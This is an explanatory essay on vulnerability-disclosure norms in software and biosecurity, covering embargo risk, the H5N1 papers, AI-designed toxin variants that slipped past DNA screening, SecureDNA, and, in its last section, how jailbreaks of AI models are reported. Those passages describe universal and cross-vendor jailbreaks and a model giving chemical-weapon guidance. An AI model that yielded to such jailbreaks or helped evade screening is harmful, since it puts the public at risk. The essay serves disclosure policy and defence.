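The flaw was also slow to repair. The affected part of EDK II had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. After the project fixed the code, each manufacturer still had to add the fix to the firmware for each of its models and get it onto customers' machines. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. Google published a technical analysis in late November, before some of the repaired firmware had reached servers.

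No length of embargo would have worked well here. At least 144 days passed between Google's discovery and the advisory, and Anthropic also found the flaw during that time. A 30-day embargo might have ended before Anthropic's discovery, but attackers would then have learned about the flaw long before most servers were safe.

### Shorter deadlines

Two weeks before it described the firmware flaw, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for the vulnerabilities it reports to others. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day period with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The company says its old policy assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely, and that neither is still true. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no figure, so outsiders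 can't check whether 30 days is about right.

Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The firmware flaw would probably have qualified. The exception is sensible, but it applies where a long wait is most dangerous, because a slow repair doesn't delay anyone else from finding the flaw.

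Project Zero is also moving towards 30 days. It is uncertain whether vendors can keep up. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that some serious flaws have already remained unfixed past a 90-day deadline. Anthropic plans to help by including a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible, and by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

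Other researchers also find flaws faster than vendors fix them. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security used AI to speed up its search for flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. The company said the work took three days, but many of the dozens of flaws it reported privately were still unfixed in late November.

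A higher rate of rediscovery makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw during an embargo. If other people find a fraction *r* of flaws within a year, and the risk is the same every day, the chance that someone finds a particular flaw during an embargo of *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365).

| Share that others find within a year | 90-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 7-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
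| 6% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 16% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 43% | 17% | 4.3% |

The 6% row is close to RAND's estimate, and 20% is the top of the range that Herr and colleagues first published. The other two rows are guesses about what much better search tools would do. At RAND's rate, a 90-day embargo was quite safe, with about a 1.5% chance of failure. If others find 90% of flaws within a year, the same embargo fails almost half the time, and a 30-day embargo still has a 17% chance of failure. Getting the risk back down to 1.5% would take an embargo of less than two and a half days, which is roughly the length Kaufman has in mind.

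The table shows the chance that anyone finds the flaw, including the many people who would report it. To estimate the harm, we can return to the invented example of a flaw that leads to 0.1 attacks a year while it is secret and 0.5 once it is public. There, publishing immediately was better than a private report only if it made the vendor fix the flaw more than five times as fast. If easier discovery raises the rate for the secret flaw to 0.4 attacks a year, the vendor only has to be more than 1.25 times as fast. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated from older data that publication speeds vendors up by a factor of about two and a half, which is too little at the original rate but more than enough at the higher one.

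This apparent revival of the case for full disclosure assumes that AI only helps attackers find flaws, but AI also helps them turn published details into working attacks. If that raises the attack rate for public flaws from 0.5 to 2 a year, publication again has to make the vendor five times as fast. A short deadline is easier to defend than immediate publication, because a vendor that meets it repairs the flaw before attackers can read the details.

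Rediscovery also weakens the case for permanent silence. With the original figures, five years of silence about a threat that nobody could fix led to 0.5 attacks, compared with 2.5 after publication, so silence prevented two. If the rate under secrecy rises to 0.4 attacks a year and nothing else changes, silence leads to two attacks. It is still the better choice, but it prevents only 0.5 attacks instead of two.

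### Whether biology is following

Nobody can count rediscoveries in biology as Herr and colleagues did for software, because people who keep a biological threat to themselves don't file duplicate reports with a vendor. Much of the argument is therefore about who has a reason to look for such threats.

When Kaufman's 2023 essay appeared on LessWrong, one commenter objected that his imagined world, full of insecure computers that nobody attacks, was almost impossible because it was unstable. Once some people noticed that they could gain an advantage, or even get a laugh, from breaking software, they would do it. They would organise and build on one another's methods, and news of their success would inspire others. The commenter could imagine nobody disclosing flaws, but not that everyone would also refrain from exploiting them.

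Kaufman agreed that the world could not have turned out that way, but he had meant it only as an illustration. The commenter also argued that the danger keeps growing while people stay silent, so openness would be painful but continued silence would be worse. Kaufman replied that this argument assumes computer security's norms are the only way to improve matters. He thought that applying them unchanged to biology would very likely kill everyone, and that people could instead make good progress by delaying, detecting and defending against pandemics.

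The commenter then asked whether so much caution meant shutting down all biological research, since anyone who understands how something works can find ways to break it. Kaufman thought stopping work in particular areas could be anything from clearly right to clearly wrong, depending on the risks and rewards. His examples were research on predicting which pathogens could cause a pandemic and research on pest-resistant crops.

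Another commenter argued that because computers protect enormous wealth, anyone who broke a general agreement to keep software flaws secret could profit. The commenter knew of no comparable reward in biology, except perhaps for antibiotics, which attack bacteria and which people will pay for. This supports Kaufman's conclusion and helps explain it. Criminals search for software flaws because they can sell them or use them to steal, while few would expect to make money from an epidemic that might also infect them. A biological secret should therefore last longer than a software secret that is equally hard to discover.

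But people other than attackers might also repeat a biological finding. Scientists build careers on publishing discoveries, and the next person to make a dangerous one may not recognize the danger. Governments may also look for weapons without expecting a profit. Secrecy also requires experts in every country to stay quiet. A third commenter asked what would happen if a biosecurity expert in Moscow, Beijing or New Delhi started speaking openly about dangerous topics, and worried that other countries would rush to release information of their own.

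AI is more likely to speed up some kinds of biological rediscovery than others. To repeat a finding, someone has to think of it and often make it work in a laboratory. There is good evidence that AI helps with the work people do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners were about four times as accurate with AI as without it, and they matched or beat experts on some tasks.

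The evidence from laboratories is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with or without AI. They estimated that AI made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even hindered them. Some participants lost time because of the AI's mistakes, and many lacked the practical skills to use good advice.

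That is a real barrier for an untrained person, but it matters less for rediscovery, because the next person to make a dangerous finding is likely to be a trained biologist. Someone with the skills and a laboratory may need only the idea, or help with a step that keeps failing. Trials have rarely tested how much AI helps such people with laboratory work. The models in the trial are also well over a year old.

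Dangerous findings in biology are probably becoming harder to keep secret, as in computer security, but unevenly. A secret that an informed person could work out from published papers is likely to last less time than it used to. One that depends on new measurements or a difficult technique should last longer, because someone still has to do the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, AI threatens the secrecy of idea hazards sooner than the secrecy of data hazards. Lewis and colleagues' advice to be most careful about the step that is hardest to discover may need updating as AI changes which step that is.

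In Bakerlee and Alexanian's hypothetical example, publishing a weapon design ten years before it would have become known anyway lengthens the world's exposure from 20 years to 30, or by 50%. If AI cut those ten years to two, publication would lengthen exposure from 28 years to 30, or by about 7%. Secrecy would still help, but defenders would have only two years to prepare. A software company can respond to faster rediscovery by patching sooner, but a biological defence may take many years to build, so the people who could build it need to hear about the threat earlier.

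## Warning defenders without publishing the details

The people who could build a defence against a biological threat work in universities, health agencies and companies around the world. A warning published to reach all of them also reaches everyone else. In the winter of 2011–12, a US advisory board wanted to share the details of two bird flu studies only with people who needed them, but it had no way to do this and eventually voted to publish.

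### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made it contagious among ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment, also in ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

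The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that its members valued the main result, that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. Nobody had known whether it could, and health officials now had a reason to prepare. But the manuscripts would also have helped someone make such a virus, so in December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that could enable misuse. This was only advice, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

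National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reported that the original plan was to give the full information to selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check their identities, send them the details and stop them from passing the details on. No such system existed, and NSABB said creating one raised complex questions, many of them legal. The people who might have used the flu data were also spread across many countries, including some where the virus was endemic. The board worried that the United States would appear to be withholding health information from them, which would damage the cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

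Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, then revised their papers. NSABB met on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions, question the two scientists and hear a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NIH accepted the advice on 20 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in early May, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* noted that month, and Fouchier's was out by the end of June.

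The majority of 12 thought Fouchier's revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term, while the minority of 6 thought it would do so immediately and directly. The majority also expected the data to improve flu monitoring in birds and people. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly contagious flu before it spread.

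Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions. NIH defended the meeting as a careful and scientifically rigorous review, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. Osterholm had a point, since the board had not worked out how to share the details selectively, though it had not rejected the idea. Both sides saw a critical need for a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate use for them. Without one, removing the details from the papers would have kept them from defenders as well as attackers.

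Lewis and colleagues describe the case as a dilemma in which one of the "bad actors" is nature. Publishing less gives less help to people who might misuse the virus, but it also makes the natural virus harder to monitor and control.

### Schneier's argument against secrecy

That June, in *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier gave virologists some lessons from computer security. He doubted that anyone could keep research like the flu papers secret, though he did not claim to know how dangerous those papers were.

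He started from the cryptographers' principle of keeping only the key secret. A lock with a changeable key is safer than one that relies on a hidden mechanism, because nobody can hide the mechanism again once it is known. A dangerous research result can't be made secret again either. It will probably also be on a networked computer, where a skilled and patient attacker can usually get it, whether or not a journal publishes it.

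Schneier thought that publishing a result without its technical details gave little protection. Computer researchers had tried this with software flaws, and others found it much easier to work out the details once they knew a flaw existed. He expected the problem to be even worse in virology, because knowing that an experiment worked can help other scientists a great deal in repeating it. He also thought the difficulty of the work wouldn't protect anyone for long, since what is impossible today may be a doctoral thesis in 20 years. He expected national restrictions to fail too, because when the US National Security Agency limited funding for some kinds of cryptography research, the work moved to Europe and Asia.

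These are good reasons to expect secrets to leak, but they don't show that publishing is better. Publishing a software flaw can get it repaired. If no patch is possible, a few years' delay may be the only protection available, and secrecy can provide that delay even if it eventually fails.

The earlier model of a threat with no fix assumed 0.1 attacks a year under secrecy and 0.5 after publication. Over five years, that came to 0.5 attacks if the secret held and 2.5 if the details were published immediately. If the secret leaks after two years, the total is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5, or 1.7 attacks. That is much worse than perfect secrecy but still better than publishing at the start.

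The same model can help decide whether to tell a few defenders. Suppose they can build a defence in three years. If they all keep the secret, the total is 0.3 attacks. If one of them leaks it after two years, the total is two years at 0.1 plus one year at 0.5, or 0.7. Telling them is better than perfect silence if the chance of that leak is below one half. If they can't build a defence, telling them only adds the risk of a leak.

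Schneier's objection to omitting details is stronger for the H5N1 announcement than for Project Zero's early notices. The notices name a product with a flaw, but an attacker still has to search the whole product to find it. The H5N1 announcement revealed much more, because other virologists learned from it what kind of experiment would succeed. Leaving out the methods protects most when the remaining steps are difficult and the announcement gives few clues about them.

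Schneier also credited the threat of full disclosure with making software vendors patch promptly, but a virologist has no vendor to pressure. Several readers of his blog objected that people can't be patched. One asked whom a virologist was supposed to tell, and another wrote that obscurity might be weak, but "it might also be all we've got."

Schneier acknowledged that a flaw in every person is worse than a flaw in every copy of Windows. He suggested that virologists might work with vaccine developers so that a vaccine would be ready when the research was published, though he admitted this would not be easy. Henning Makholm, a commenter, doubted that anyone could keep the research secret for the years or decades a medical defence can take to develop. His objection is serious for most new pathogens, but it matters much less when the weakness is in a defence that people built against pathogens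 and toxins, because they may be able to repair it quickly.

### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous requests with software that mostly looks for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

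Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used openly available AI tools to design variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. Virtually all of the designs passed the companies' screening systems, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Tech reports that four companies took part in this first test, while Microsoft names two, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Microsoft worked with their chief executives and chief scientists.

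The two researchers did the work for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington in October 2023. They wrote up the result in an internal report, which Horvitz dates to 27 October in *The Paraphrase Project*. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought a copy to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

They then had to decide whom to tell. Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handled zero-days, and adopted a procedure modelled on the computer emergency response teams that coordinate software repairs. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, a research company that makes screening software, joined the group. Its members reasoned that there was no point in excluding anyone who already knew enough to repeat the experiment within a few hours.

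For ten months, the group worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test the software and write patches. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the group delayed public disclosure until the patches were in place and widely adopted. The full study appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the internal report.

Researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the original screening software did not catch them consistently, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins.

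The updated software still missed 3% of the variants that most needed catching. That figure is only as accurate as the computer predictions the researchers used to decide which variants were likely to work. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both keep working and get past the updated software.

The project closely resembles coordinated disclosure because the vulnerability was in a product, software that was supposed to stop people from ordering the DNA for ricin. The companies responsible for that software could change it. The patch repaired the software but left ricin itself just as poisonous. Nobody could have sent a similar patch to the people H5N1 might infect.

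The companies also wanted the problem fixed. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at Twist, said the public needs to be able to trust companies that use such powerful technology. Microsoft set no deadline and waited for the patches to spread, which worked because the vendors were willing. If the vendors had ignored the report, Microsoft would have been in a much harder position. Publishing the method might have forced them to act, but it would have exposed everyone else to the risk in the meantime.

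As in computer security, writing the patch was not enough. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI*, published in June 2026, describes most screening as voluntary and uneven. Members of the industry's main consortium monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, so even perfect software at every member company would leave a large gap. A bill before the US Senate, S. 3741, would make screening mandatory.

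In July 2026 the team tested the patched software again, cutting the redesigned sequences into short fragments to see whether four tools would still recognise them (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The tools still depend on resemblance to something known, so they will stop being effective if AI becomes able to design working toxins that barely resemble natural ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, would be a more lasting fix, but none is ready for use.

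### Who can see the withheld data

Before publishing in *Science*, Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to reveal. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the study and build on it, while others urged restraint. Microsoft then adopted a form of managed access, in which only vetted people receive sensitive data or tools, under stated conditions.

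The main findings are public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and software. IBBIS sorts this material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who apply for access must give their name, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee checks that they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.

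Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material that stops being dangerous, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. To Microsoft's knowledge, the arrangement was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Wittmann and colleagues used the same arrangement for the supplementary data from their 2026 study.

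NSABB had no such system in 2012, and the flu papers would have been a harder case for one. The people who want the Paraphrase data are mostly specialists in protein design or screening, and the companies that needed the information most urgently had it before publication. The flu data might have been useful to health laboratories in dozens of countries, which could have needed it quickly, and some of which might not have trusted a committee abroad to decide who could see it.

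Critics of biosecurity's informal silence complain that it concentrates power, and managed access reduces that problem without removing it. Applicants know that the material exists, whom to ask and what they must provide, which is much better than hoping to meet the right person. But the committee still decides who counts as legitimate, and IBBIS has ties to the study. Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote it, works at IBBIS and also co-wrote the guidance for newcomers on avoiding information hazards. Critics who can't get access have to judge the study from its public parts.

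The promise of secrecy is also less troubling than the non-disclosure agreements in some bug bounties, because here the public already knows about the weakness and the repair. The agreement covers only the material that would help someone exploit any weakness that remains. Schneier's warning about computer networks still applies, since whoever holds the data must protect it for as long as it is dangerous.

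### Checking orders against a hidden list

DNA companies also need to know which sequences to look for, but a list of the most dangerous ones would interest attackers too. Readers discussed who should hold such a list in the comments on *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter called slg imagined researchers discovering a virus that would probably cause a pandemic if released. Most people would want screening software to recognise it, but some also wanted the list to be public. Slg thought publishing the list could be very risky, especially if it explained what made each entry dangerous.

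Slg had linked to an article by Diggans and a colleague as an example of support for a public list. Another commenter, jtm, pointed out that the article also discussed giving only DNA companies access to the list, or even letting them check orders against it without seeing it. Slg accepted the correction and dropped the reference. Restricting the list to companies would keep it from most people, but every DNA company worldwide would have a copy that someone could steal.

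Kaufman added that benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, would complicate matters further. A manufacturer could put the list inside every machine, where it would be much harder to protect. The machine could instead send each order to a screening service, but customers often regard their orders as trade secrets. Kaufman preferred a third approach, used by the SecureDNA system, in which the machine sends the order in a form that hides its contents. Jtm replied that some customers would still insist on machines with no outside connection.

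*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureDNA works. The DNA company's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, and a central database looks for exact matches with pieces of the sequences on its list. The system compares scrambled versions of the pieces to keep both the order and the list private. The scrambling uses a secret key that neither the DNA company nor the database has, because the pieces are so short that someone could otherwise scramble every possible one and see which results matched.

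Simple multiplication illustrates the method. Suppose the company turns a piece of the order into the number 6. It multiplies this by a random number, 5, and sends the result, 30, to a separate keyserver. The keyserver multiplies 30 by its secret key, 7, and returns 210. The company divides by its random number and gets 42, which is 6 × 7. The hazards in the database went through the same process, so if the piece is one of them, the database will contain 42.

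The keyserver receives only 30, which doesn't reveal what the customer ordered. The database receives 42 but can't turn it back into 6 without the key. In this toy version, the company could work out the key by dividing 42 by 6, so the real system uses a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The keyserver also limits how many pieces a company can check, which stops anyone from discovering the list by trying every possibility.

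A thief who stole the key could undo much of this protection, so SecureDNA divides the key among five keyservers. Any three can process an order together without reassembling the key. The system replaces the shares every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next change. Splitting the key and regularly replacing its shares follows Schneier's advice about changeable keys, though the hazards on the list can't be replaced in the same way.

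Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 past orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China, totalling 67 million letters of DNA. It would have recommended refusing 0.27% of the orders. Thirty of those recommendations were false alarms, or about one in every 5,000 orders. Laboratories with permission to work on a listed pathogen can attach a digital certificate from their biosafety officer, which lets the order through and notifies the people responsible.

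Governments could eventually use such a system to screen for a new threat without publicly acknowledging it. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours said companies may fill dangerous orders because officials won't tell them what to refuse. With this system, companies could block those orders without learning the secret. But outside scientists couldn't check whether an undisclosed entry belonged on the list, and a customer might struggle to challenge a refusal that nobody was allowed to explain.

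The technique also works only for machines and companies that use it. One commenter on Kaufman's post argued that nobody could build a synthesiser that would withstand a hostile government, which could take it apart or build its own. Kaufman replied that screening was still worthwhile if it made harm more difficult. For example, a colleague is more likely to notice someone who has to dismantle a machine in a shared laboratory. He thought the easier cases should come first, since much of the risk came from individuals rather than governments.

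### Restricting data before AI can learn from it

A more ambitious proposal would limit access to some biological data as soon as scientists create it. Some AI models learn from biological data much as chatbots learn from text. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) worry that such a model might help someone design a more dangerous virus if it were trained on data about what makes viruses more dangerous. Their paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

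| Level | Data covered, in outline | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
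| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people | Screening beforehand |

For the two highest levels, scientists would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their programs to the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use patient records this way, including through OpenSAFELY in England. Such systems are expensive, especially if they must also train large AI models, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to help pay for them.

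An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed date, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. These provisions are meant to avoid problems seen with earlier controls. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

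More than 100 researchers endorsed the broader idea of data controls in a statement after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the original Asilomar meeting. A much smaller group later proposed the framework's five levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* mistakenly reported that the larger group had endorsed the framework itself.

Some AI developers already voluntarily leave risky data out of their models' training. According to Iraola Iribarren's *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (2026), the team behind Evo 2, an openly available DNA model, excluded viruses that infect people and other complex organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this made the model worse at tasks involving human viruses, but that further training on such data improved it again. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the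 UK's AI Security Institute, similarly found that leaving data out of protein models' training can weaken selected abilities without much effect on others, but that further training may undo this.

This evidence supports controlling the data itself, because one developer achieves little by leaving data out if anyone can download it. It also shows a limit of the proposal, which covers only new data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports managed access but thinks trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. She expects the controls to matter because scientists have yet to produce most of the data future models will need.

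Controls could also delay defenders during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, discusses what might have happened if the rules had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells. Vaccine developers used this work before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, but much of it might have fallen into level 3 or 4 under the rules.

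Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become. A panel that waited for clear evidence could have delayed vaccine developers by weeks. One solution would be to suspend the restrictions automatically when an unfamiliar human disease appears and let the panel restore them later. That would avoid delays, but the panel could not recall data that scientists had already published.

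The pathogen proposal would also hinder some ordinary research. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports that stricter security requirements for human genetic data have delayed scientists and led some to look for workarounds. The pathogen proposal would affect a much narrower set of data, and its guaranteed deadlines might help, but small laboratories could still find compliance difficult. It would also need support from every country with a major biology industry, because scientists in a country that didn't adopt it could publish the same kind of data openly.

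The proposal's most uncertain assumption is that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn about that trait. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genetic sequences to predict how well viruses will thrive, without laboratory measurements of what the sequences do. If that approach keeps improving, controlling access to those measurements would offer little protection. Governments would then have to consider restricting ordinary viral sequences, which far more scientists use and which public health agencies need to track disease.

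## Reporting a way around an AI model's safeguards

When a model has already learned something dangerous, its developer relies on training, filters and monitoring to stop it from giving harmful help. People keep finding ways around these safeguards, called jailbreaks. Anyone who discovers one faces the same choice as the programmer with the hospital's software, but often can't find anyone at the company who will take the report.

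### How far a jailbreak resembles a software flaw

A company that runs a model on its own servers can deploy a fix more easily than most software vendors, because it can update its filters for every user at once without waiting for customers such as hospitals to install a patch. Many of these filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. In June 2026, after the US government reacted to a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the company trained a new classifier and put it into service within three weeks.

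Unlike a good software patch, which removes the flaw, a classifier usually only makes a jailbreak succeed less often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after five attempts would reduce that chance to about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. Still, a classifier protects much better when somebody watches for repeated attempts.

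Stricter filters also block more harmless requests, so they usually disrupt customers more than software patches do. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and it admits that the new classifier interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

People in the field disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) disputes Google's claim, arguing that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that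 tests models for developers before release.

Both sides could be right, because a company may block one class of jailbreak quickly and still face many others. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two of four leading models. The research used only combinations of simple, public techniques. In 2017, Ablon similarly argued that fixing one software flaw protects users only modestly if flaws are plentiful. A jailbreak report may therefore be most useful as an example of a class that the company hasn't blocked yet.

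The same jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. This resembles a flaw in a shared technical standard, where each vendor has to write its own fix. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists one jailbreak that worked on eight companies' services and another that worked on seven, each with almost identical wording across services. CERT/CC notified most vendors 50 days before it published, but it notified X only 17 days before.

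The note says that various vendors gave statements and changed their services, but its list of seven vendors includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its architecture. A customer who read the note couldn't tell which services were still exposed.

Jailbreaks differ most seriously from software flaws when the model's answers are themselves hazardous. Once customers have installed a patch, a demonstration of the old flaw is of little use to attackers. But the proof of a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons may be a set of instructions that stays dangerous after the company has blocked the jailbreak. To show that the finding is serious, the reporter has to obtain the instructions, keep them and send them to someone, and an expert has to read them to judge whether they would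 work.

Barton-Cooper ran into this problem in October 2025, when he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, at the company's email address for such reports. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A software researcher would say he had done the right thing, but Bakerlee and Alexanian, who ask people to keep sensitive details out of email altogether, might worry about sending the screenshots that way, even with the redactions.

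### What the companies accept

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The table summarises the rules as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them.

| Channel | Who can report | Secrecy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks unless the company consents | Yes |
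| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications | Yes |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement; reporters coordinate the date of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies | No |
| Google's disclosure programme | Excludes jailbreaks; users can flag an answer in the product | Not applicable | No |
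| Meta's disclosure programme | Excludes jailbreaks | Not applicable | No |
| SpaceXAI's bounty | Excludes jailbreaks; refers people to an email address | Not applicable | No |

The two closed bounties have no equivalent of the 90-day deadline, so a participant who reports a jailbreak may never be free to discuss it. It also isn't clear whether they may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar objections.

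Someone who won't sign, or whom the company doesn't accept, has no safe place to report a CBRN jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two alternatives. The button for marking an answer as unsafe produces no acknowledgement, and the form for reporting unlawful content carries a notice that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action. Both are for complaints about a particular answer, with no place to explain the method that produced it.

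Personal contacts at AI companies help, but they aren't enough. Gleave knows people at many of the companies and says they listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

The gap extends beyond the leading developers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 mentioned AI risks in their policies, so the percentages that follow can't refer to all 264. Vendors accepted reports of model theft in 90% of cases, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false.

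Judging by these figures, vendors are most open to reports of flaws that harm the vendors themselves. The public may have other concerns, since Piao and colleagues found that most of the 320 public incidents they examined involved harmful or misleading content. Many firms in their sample make products that could hardly help anyone build a weapon, so the 36% is a better measure of the industry's practices than of the danger.

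The companies have some good reasons for secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company has blocked it, anyone can use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Instructions for a weapon should stay secret even after the company has blocked the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says an earlier bounty was invite-only so that the company could give timely feedback. That is a reason to keep the group small, but it doesn't explain why its members should stay silent afterwards.

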